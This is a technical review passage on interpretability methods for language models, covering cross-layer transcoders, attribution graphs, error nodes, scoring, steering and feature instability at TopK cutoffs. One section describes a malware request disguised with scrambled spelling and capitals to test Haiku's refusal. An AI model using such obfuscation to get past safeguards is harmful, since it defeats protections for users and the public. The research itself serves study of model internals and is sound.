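The rows of E_ℓ are reading directions. The columns of D_{k→ℓ} are the directions in which features at layer *k* contribute to the MLP output at layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error, summed over layers, plus the penalty

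λ Σ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

where dᵢ joins together all the output directions of feature *i*, and *c* is a constant. For small coefficients, this penalty grows in proportion to the coefficient, as an L1 penalty does. For large ones it levels off, so training hardly shrinks strong features but still pushes weak ones toward zero.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the explanations. Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced all of them to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other in later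 layers. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

Transcoders leave an error, as SAEs do. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. They excluded tokens with extremely large activations, since these tokens can make FVU misleadingly low. With 10 active features in every layer, the average FVU was 27.6%, but it exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19.

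Zhuo and colleagues then ranked the features of all layers together and kept the 360 highest-scoring ones for each token. Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 features each, and the last layer averaged 0.9. This lowered the FVU in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and raised it in the last nine layers. The overall average fell only to 27.1%, so a poor division of features among layers accounts for little of the error.

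### The replacement model and its local version

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Attention works as usual, but each layer's features now read a residual stream that errors in earlier layers have changed.

The replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token in only about 50% of cases, so it is a poor basis for explaining individual answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from every other token, and the denominators used to rescale activations. The only nonlinear steps left are the cutoffs that determine whether each feature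 is active.

On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. As with error nodes in SAE circuits, this is true whatever the transcoder has learned, even if it always outputs zero. Suppose an MLP computes x², the transcoder has learned 2x, and x is 3 on the prompt. The MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder 6, so the error is 3. The local replacement adds this error as a constant, so it computes 2x + 3, which is also 9. If x changes to 4, however, the MLP outputs 16 and the local replacement 11. If x changes to 0, they output 0 and 3.

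*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, also says that the two models behave identically only on the given input. To show that they use the same mechanism, researchers have to change something and compare the results. A small error doesn't show this either. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function, which would give different outputs on unfamiliar text.

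Addition may be an example. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as the 6 + 9 feature described earlier. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations that reimplemented the method, say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometry.

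### Influence and the two scores

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the output logits and the errors. There is one error node for each layer and token. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's coefficient and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its encoder score. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because a recorded constant has no explained cause.

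Many effects pass through several features, so Ameisen and colleagues also calculate indirect influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

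B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

In a hypothetical graph with one input, one feature and one output, the output gets 0.6 of its incoming influence from the feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature gets 0.7 from the input and 0.3 from a second error node. The input's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second error node's influence, which also passes through the feature, is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. So 42% of the influence on the output traces back to the input, and the other 58% (0.40 + 0.18) to the error nodes.

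The replacement score is the share of influence that begins at the input, here 0.42. The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming edges that come from features or embeddings, averaged over nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The output has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.7 and a weight of 0.6, so completeness is (0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6)/(1 + 0.6), or about 0.64.

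Replacement scores fall as paths get longer. If features account for 90% of the input at every step, a two-step path has a replacement score of 0.81 and a seven-step path 0.48, while completeness is 0.9 in both cases. This may be one reason cross-layer transcoders have much higher replacement scores than per-layer ones. On a prompt the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer graph had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

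Neither score gives the direction of an error's effect. If the feature adds 3 to a logit and the error subtracts 2, their normalized shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and removing the error would raise the logit from 1 to 3. If the error added 2 instead, the shares would be the same, but removing it would lower the logit from 5 to 3.

Making a replacement model more accurate does not always raise its replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the replacement model, without error nodes, would better match the original model's predictions. This lowered the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. They also tried adding a linear connection from each MLP's input to its output. This reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score in GPT-2, perhaps because the connection also passed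 along errors from earlier layers.

A graph can also have a perfect replacement score and still be useless. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from the model's own neurons, and a graph that includes all of them scores 1 because it has no error. It is more useful to compare graphs with equally few active parts. With 10 to 100 active parts, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. This result favors transcoders less strongly than Ameisen and colleagues' comparison with their thresholded-neuron baseline.

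Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the models and prompts differ. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are much smaller than Haiku.

### Pruning by influence

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalized strength by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. Besides cutting the number of nodes tenfold, these settings typically reduce the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand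 and call them arbitrary.

The table shows how the node threshold affects one published graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness scores count pruned nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12. The first nodes removed are individually minor, but by the default setting, each removal already reduces completeness much more.

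A graph pruned to keep 80% of the influence may explain less than 80% of the answer. In the small graph above, the four nodes that lead to the output have influences of 0.6, 0.42, 0.4 and 0.18, for a total of 1.6. The published procedure keeps nodes as long as their running total stays within 80%, or 1.28, so it would keep the feature and the input and drop both error nodes. The resulting diagram would look like a complete explanation, and readers would have to check the scores to learn that 58% of the influence begins in the errors.

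How a study counts the omitted parts therefore matters. When Lindsey and colleagues prune a feature, they add its contribution to the error node for the same layer and token, so the replacement score falls. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces circuits in image generators, never prunes error nodes. It also has separate nodes for contributions left untraced because of the computing budget, which distinguishes what the transcoder failed to learn from what the search left out. Studies of language models often limit their tracing in a similar way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, traces only the 7,500 most influential features.

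You can get a graph with a given number of nodes by training sparser transcoders or by pruning more of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues tried different combinations on GPT-2 and found that using either method alone gave worse replacement scores. They recommend training transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. The features that matter are easier to choose once the prompt and the answer are known.

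Published diagrams are usually smaller still, because researchers pick out the interesting parts and group similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these simplified diagrams, which they say often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a math problem. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, score one such diagram, which shows how Gemma 2 2B completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It has 21 features in five groups. Its completeness is 0.70 and its replacement score is 0.30, so 30% of the influence on the answer runs from the input through the features shown. An automatic grouping with 458 features had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

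### Refusals that begin in error nodes

Error nodes do the most harm when they come early in the causal chain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not use the graph to trace what had activated those features or to explain how Haiku recognized the request as harmful.

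The transcoder may have done badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. If so, attribution graphs will tend to be least informative about unusual inputs, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Other prompts are affected too. Lindsey and colleagues report that there are often too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

### Inactive features

An inactive feature can also be part of an explanation. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that promote answers such as "I can't answer that". Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress these "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, or makes up an answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

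By default, the graph leaves out features whose coefficient is zero, because an edge is proportional to its source's coefficient. Suppose a "can't answer" feature lowers an answer's logit by twice its coefficient. A question adds 2 to the feature's encoder score, and a familiar person in the question subtracts 5. With a familiar person, the score is −3, so the coefficient and the feature's edge to the output are both zero. If the person were unfamiliar, the coefficient would be 2 and the logit would fall by 4. The person's familiarity therefore raises the logit by 4 through a feature that does not appear in the graph.

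Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters. Mazur and colleagues break down a feature's encoder score instead of its coefficient, so their method would show the +2 and the −5 even though the feature is inactive. Finding the right feature among millions of inactive ones is harder. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active on at least one. They also suggest looking for features that a single ablation would activate.

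Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem. Researchers often try to separate useful connections from interference by checking whether two features tend to be active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so a strong and important connection can look unused.

### Frozen attention

The graph also leaves out the reasons for the model's attention patterns. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph in Ameisen and colleagues connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. The usual explanation is that certain attention heads attend to whatever followed the current word earlier in the text.

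The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in cases like these.

The scores do not reflect this gap. Both count influence that passes through the frozen attention patterns, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still leave out the reason for the answer.

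### Testing the graphs on the original model

Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of its effect on the output better than its coefficient or its direct edge to the output did. They also measured how much ablating each feature changed later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked all the pairs of features in the same order.

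This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the model, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the ablations, so the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the weights used to build the graph. If a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C, then ablating A is nearly certain to reduce B. The effects on C and the output are the informative part of the test.

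Such predictions only partly hold for the addition circuit. For "36+59=", the model normally answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, which keeps the original tens digit but ends in the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

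In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 would have exactly that error, so the models appear to differ mainly in the direction of the effect at that layer. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen denominators cause this growth, since the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement does not.

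Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but in this test their responses to changes matched the original model's slightly less well in direction and considerably less well in size. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects over a few layers than for long chains of causes.

### Steering past zero

To change the model's answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to do more than set features to zero. They typically multiplied the features' coefficients by −1, and sometimes by a more negative number. For the acronym "DAG", for example, the group of features for "say a word with A in second place" contained only one feature. Multiplying its coefficient by −1 hardly changed the answer, but multiplying by −5 did.

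Multiplying a group of labeled features by a negative number may suppress a concept more fully than setting them to zero because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Suppose a concept adds 10 to a logit, of which 6 comes from the labeled features and 4 from error nodes and features outside the group. Setting the labeled features to zero leaves 4. Multiplying them by −1 changes their contribution to −6, which more than offsets the remaining 4 and gives a total of −2.

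A large enough multiple can also make an unimportant group look important. If the labeled features supplied only 1 of the 10, multiplying them by −10 would change the total to −10 + 9 = −1. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a group of features can control an answer, but not how much the group normally contributes. In the steering experiments, the researchers also often tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the normal contribution even harder to judge.

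Comparing groups of features under the same procedure is more informative. Birardi and Paulo tried to switch Gemma's answer from one state capital to another by suppressing the features for the first state and amplifying those for the second. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs with their automatically labeled groups, 4.2% with the features that had the highest influence in the graph, matched for total influence, and 0.7% with random features from the same layers. The labeled groups also did better on questions about books, products and paintings, though they succeeded only 18.9% of the time on paintings.

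The influence score also counts features that every state capital question needs, such as those for "capital", so it does not identify the features that can change an answer to a particular alternative. A reader who sees only the most influential nodes may miss the ones that determine which capital the model names.

### Detecting faulty reasoning from error nodes

The size of error nodes might be informative even though the nodes cannot be interpreted. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used error nodes to help detect mistakes in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built an attribution graph for each step of a written solution and summarized it in numbers that included the total and average influence of the error nodes, the number of active features, the strength of those features' coefficients and the density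 of the graph. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

The table compares its AUC with that of the best alternative method on each task. All the best alternatives used only the model's output probabilities or logits.

| Task | Attribution graph | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 0.702 | 0.626 |

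Probes on the average activation of each step scored at most 0.56. The graphs evidently contain information that is hard to get from these simpler sources. But the arithmetic detector would be impractical. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37% of the correct ones. Since only 1.2% of steps were wrong, about 97% of its warnings would be false alarms.

The patterns also depended on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on the school problems, and one trained on the school problems scored 0.458 on Boolean logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance on arithmetic and all of it on the school problems.

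It isn't clear how much the error nodes contribute. Zhao and colleagues removed one family of measurements at a time. Removing the family that includes error-node influence lowered the AUC on arithmetic the most, from 0.925 to 0.883. But that family also includes the influence and strength of ordinary features, and they did not test the error nodes separately. In one example, they corrected a mistake by setting a single "multiplication" feature to zero, after which the model correctly did the addition first. This supports a role for the feature in that mistake but doesn't show whether the error nodes played one.

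### Adding attention to the graphs

The attention gap has seen more progress. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score, and a higher score means that one token takes more from the other. Before the softmax, and leaving aside details such as position, the score is

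score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the activation at the token that is looking, x_k is the activation at the token it may attend to, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. Each activation is a sum of SAE features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives a list of terms, one for each pair of parts, which add up to the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the second "Aunt" with similar features at "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from "Sally" in 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to change so many heads partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

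For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. This result confirmed the main part of an explanation that Ameisen and colleagues could previously only guess at.

The reconstruction error affects this method twice, because each score multiplies two activations. If features supply 80% of what a head reads from each of two tokens, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score. The other 36% involves the error from at least one of the tokens. To limit the error, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. They also tried two other designs, but these accumulated more error from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the resulting graphs. With SAEs, however, effects through the MLPs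 are no longer linear, so a graph may apply only very close to the original prompt.

The method explains attention scores but not the competition between tokens. A token can receive attention because its own score is high or because the other tokens' scores are low. The data include the low scores, but researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand, which is similar to the problem with inactive features.

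Other groups have tried different ways to make attention readable. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a few directions in which the two tokens' features must align to produce a high attention score. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, replaces both attention and the MLPs with sparse, interpretable parts. Neuronpedia users can now generate attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, according to the site's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

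In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of replacement on Leela Chess Zero. They measured the connections by removing each feature and running the rest of the model, instead of calculating them from frozen weights. These measurements include any changes in attention that follow from removing a feature, which a graph with frozen attention leaves out. In one position, White could checkmate in one move, but the model gave that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a more cautious one. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmating move's lower probability to features that put too much weight on a defensive pawn.

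## Features close to the selection cutoff

When researchers change one feature to test an attribution graph, much of the response in a later TopK SAE comes from features near the cutoff, which is the K-th largest score. A feature just below the cutoff has a coefficient of zero, but a tiny rise in its score can give it a coefficient as large as the cutoff.

### The margin

Suppose an SAE with K = 2 gives three features scores of 1.00, 0.52 and 0.50, so the coefficients are (1.00, 0.52, 0). If an intervention in an earlier layer raises the third score by 0.03, the third feature replaces the second and the coefficients become (1.00, 0, 0.53). This change has length √(0.52² + 0.53²) = 0.74, about 25 times the change in the score. An attribution graph that keeps the old selection predicts no change, because neither of the selected scores moved.

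Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines a feature's margin as the distance its score can move before its selection changes. If p is the feature's score, and θ_K and θ_{K+1} are the K-th and next-largest scores, then

margin = p − max(θ_{K+1}, 0) for a selected feature

margin = p − max(θ_K, 0) for an unselected feature

The margins in the example are 0.50, 0.02 and −0.02. A feature enters the selection when its margin becomes positive and leaves when it becomes negative. In a JumpReLU SAE, the margin is the score minus the feature's own cutoff, and the coefficient jumps when the score crosses that cutoff. In a ReLU SAE, the margin is the score itself, so the coefficient rises continuously from zero as the feature enters.

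The margin between selected and unselected features is often very small. In the public TopK SAEs that Li examined, the closest unselected feature was typically 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) studied an SAE that selects 256 of its 2,048 features and found a median gap of 0.0001 between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one.

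Baker and Li also trained SAEs that add random noise to the scores before selection. They ran the same token through each SAE twice and divided the number of features selected both times by the number selected at least once. This overlap was 0.075 to 0.29 for TopK SAEs, compared with 0.067 for two random selections. JumpReLU SAEs with similar sparsity had an overlap of about 0.71, perhaps because each feature's cutoff does not depend on the other features' noisy scores. Even the weakest noise was hundreds of times the median gap, so these results don't show how much selections vary on ordinary text.

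### Entering and leaving features

Li used pairs of SAEs at consecutive layers to measure how often the selection changes. The main pair is from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, and each SAE selects 16 of 32,768 features. At 512 tokens, Li changed each selected feature in the first SAE, one at a time, and recorded the effect on the second SAE.

Zeroing one feature changed which features the second SAE selected in 84% of cases on the main pair, and in 74–89% across five public TopK pairs. Reducing a coefficient by a tenth changed the selection in 19–25% of cases. When zeroing changed the selection, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in the coefficients.

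ReLU SAEs behaved very differently from TopK SAEs. In a public pair of ReLU SAEs trained on a version of the same model, zeroing one feature moved at least one later feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU and TopK SAEs were also trained differently, but their selection rules alone would produce this kind of difference.

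### The margin graph

Both of the graphs that Li compares use gradients to predict the change Δp in every later score. The standard graph adds these changes only to the coefficients of features that were already selected. The margin graph adds them to all the scores and selects again:

predicted coefficients = TopK(p + Δp)

A prediction's error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true coefficient changes, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. In the three-feature example, the standard graph has an error of 1 and the margin graph has an error of 0.

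When Li zeroed single features in the main pair, selecting features again cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. On the other four public TopK pairs, the error fell from 0.774–0.803 to 0.032–0.128. On the ReLU pair, where the old selection matters much less, it fell from 0.075 to 0.022.

Most of the improvement comes from re-ranking the features. Li also tried comparing the predicted scores with the old cutoff, which in the example would add the third feature without removing the second. The median error on the main pair, averaged over zeroing and milder interventions, was 0.516 with the old cutoff and 0.033 with re-ranking.

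Closeness to the cutoff only partly predicts which features will enter the selection. When Li supplied the correct number of entering features, choosing the unselected features closest to the cutoff identified 43% of them on the main pair. Choosing those with the largest predicted rise in score identified only 3%, presumably because most large rises happen to features far below the cutoff. The margin graph's ranking, which uses both the original score and its predicted change, identified 85%.

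The margin graph would be exact if the layer between the two SAEs were linear, but its predictions get worse as researchers remove more features together. When Li removed all 16 selected features in the main pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Rerunning the layer gives the exact answer and was faster in Li's tests, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a data-center GPU, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. The margin graph is therefore more useful for diagnosing errors in attribution graphs than for saving compute.

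### The canceling change in the reconstruction error

More accurate coefficients did not improve predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on verb agreement, as Marks and colleagues did, with prompts such as "The author near the cabinets". The output was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

Li changed features at the last token in the first SAE of the main pair and measured the true change in the output. Li then took the original activation at the second SAE's layer, replaced its coefficients with the predicted ones, kept the original reconstruction error and ran the rest of the model. The table shows how far the resulting change in the output was from the true change, averaged over 4,893 interventions that moved the output by at least 0.034.

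| Coefficients inserted | Mean error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even the exact coefficients did worse than assuming that the intervention had no effect, so inaccurate predictions of the coefficients can't be the main problem. The problem is the old reconstruction error. An activation is x = Dz + b + e, so its change has two parts:

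Δx = DΔz + Δe

Suppose the three features in the example have orthonormal directions and their scores are the activation's exact coordinates. Before the intervention, the SAE reconstructs the first two components and leaves 0.50 along the third direction in the error. Afterward, it reconstructs the first and third components and leaves 0.52 along the second direction in the error. The table shows the result of changing the coefficients but not the error.

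| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| True activation after the intervention | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Old coefficients, old error | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| New coefficients, old error | 1.00 | 0 | 1.03 |

The true activation changes by only 0.03. Combining the new coefficients with the old reconstruction error removes the second component entirely and counts the third twice, once in its new coefficient and once in the old error. In the model itself, the reconstruction error also changes, which cancels almost all of the swap.

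Li found the same pattern in the real SAEs. For the public TopK pairs, Li multiplied the coefficient change of each entering or leaving feature by that feature's direction and added the results. Across interventions that changed the selection, the sum was a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the model's activation. On the ReLU pair, the ratio was 0.045. Using the exact coefficients with the new error necessarily reproduced the output exactly, because together they make up the true activation.

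Double counting could also explain why adding random features to the standard graph's prediction did less harm than adding the features that enter in the margin graph. When Li added only the entering features, the mean error was 0.247, compared with 0.185 for the same number of random features. Part of an entering feature's signal is probably already in the standard graph's error term, so adding the feature exaggerates a component that the model is likely to use.

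The problem also affects predictions that pass through two layers. Li converted the exact coefficient changes in a middle SAE back into an activation change and passed it through the next layer. The median error in the third SAE's coefficients was 0.996, about as bad as predicting no change. Predicting the activation change through both layers without the middle SAE gave an error of 0.053.

SAE coefficients are therefore not the model's own variables. A researcher might report that removing one feature turned a second feature off and a third one on. This can be true of the coefficients even if the model's activation has barely changed along either direction. The encoder scores change smoothly with the activation, so they better indicate how much the model changed.

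Experiments that hold the reconstruction error fixed need the same caution. The fixed errors in Li and Subramani's circuits could make a feature look either less or more important than it is. The feature can look too important if changing it moves a later feature across its cutoff, because the fixed error does not cancel the jump in the later feature's coefficient. Transcoders with JumpReLU cutoffs could have this problem too, because their output jumps at a cutoff while the output of the MLP they imitate changes smoothly. Li did not test transcoders.

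The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs in a very small model. The standard attribution graph still predicted the output clearly better than assuming no change, so the gradual changes in the selected features contained useful information.

### Transfer between training seeds

The cutoff also makes it harder to compare SAEs trained from different random seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

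Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features, which almost never recurred across SAEs, had little effect on reconstruction or prediction loss. The effect was small even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable features being active less often. Yet the unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same subspace, so the SAEs had apparently divided the same region of activation space into different directions.

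Li tested whether the attribution graph of one SAE pair could be rebuilt from the graph of another pair with a different seed. Matching features one to one reproduced 22% of the graph's squared size. Writing each feature of the first pair as a combination of up to 32 features from the second raised this to 57%.

The combinations reproduced 85% of the part of the graph that involves only the first pair's selected features when Li used all the features of the second pair. The figure fell to 47% when Li kept only the features that the second pair had selected on the same token.

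A signal can pass the cutoff in one SAE and miss it in another because the two SAEs divide it differently. Suppose both SAEs have a cutoff of 0.52, and the first represents the signal with one feature whose coefficient is 0.70. If that feature's direction lies halfway between two perpendicular features of the second SAE, each of those has a coefficient of 0.70/√2, or about 0.49, so the second SAE drops the entire signal while the first keeps it.

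Most of the loss came from features relatively close to the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the second pair's unselected features nearest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. But each SAE selects only 32 of its 16,384 features, so a tenth of the unselected features is about 1,600. The missing signal may therefore be spread over far more features than the few that narrowly missed being selected.

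Two pairs of SAEs that started from the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order had nearly the same problem, with a fall from 85% to 51%. So starting from the same weights is not enough to make two SAEs select the same parts of a signal.

### Dropout under paraphrase

Rewording a text can push features across the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, by Huang and colleagues, defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when someone rewords a passage that activates it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* used newly generated passages instead of paraphrases. In that study, 82 of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

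Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short passages and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They then varied K and the number of features separately. The table gives results for rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. The last column gives the share of passages on which the K-th score and the next one differed by less than 0.01.

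| K | Sensitivity of rare features | Passages with a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Increasing the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 barely changed sensitivity. Someone who chose K by reconstruction error alone would end up with less reliable rare features, because increasing K made the reconstruction more accurate but those features less reliable.

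Huang and colleagues sorted the features selected by an SAE with K = 128 into eight equal groups by their margin above the cutoff. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% of features dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. In a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, dropout also fell, from 61.8% in the nearest group to 1.5% in the farthest.

This is strong evidence that the margin predicts dropout, but the small gaps in the table are unlikely to be the main cause. In the fourth group, with margins of about 0.56 to 0.88, 68% of features still dropped out, so paraphrasing must have changed the scores or the cutoff by far more than 0.01. A simpler explanation is that a larger K admits weaker features, which a moderate change in the activation can remove.

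Some of these dropouts are also less abrupt than the swaps Li studied. When K is large, the K-th highest score is often negative, and the SAE sets that feature's coefficient to zero even though it is among the top K. When a feature drops out because its score falls below zero, its coefficient shrinks gradually to zero, so there is no sudden change for the reconstruction error to cancel.

The test has other weaknesses. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a passage before encoding them, although they had trained the SAEs on single tokens. Some features represent a particular word or grammatical form, and these should turn off when a paraphrase removes it. The study also did not test whether a feature dropping out of the encoding affects the model's output. If a competing feature displaces one that is still present in the activation, the displaced feature's signal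 moves into the reconstruction error, where the model can still use it.

### Training features to keep their rank

One possible fix is to widen the gap at the cutoff on every passage. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the share of passages with a small gap fell from 54% to 27%, but reconstruction error quadrupled and the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.585 to 0.428.

Their preferred method, pairwise rank stabilization, instead tries to keep the same features above the cutoff in both versions of a passage. For each feature that is active on the original passage, it adds a penalty proportional to

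max(0, 0.01 − (a − B))

where a is the feature's score on the paraphrase and B is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the paraphrase's cutoff. The penalty is zero once the feature is at least 0.01 above this average.

The method raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.585 to 0.707 on the passages used to choose its settings, and from 0.467 to 0.555 on new passages. Reconstruction error rose by only about 1%. The share of passages with a small gap remained at 54%, so the improvement came from changing which features stayed selected.

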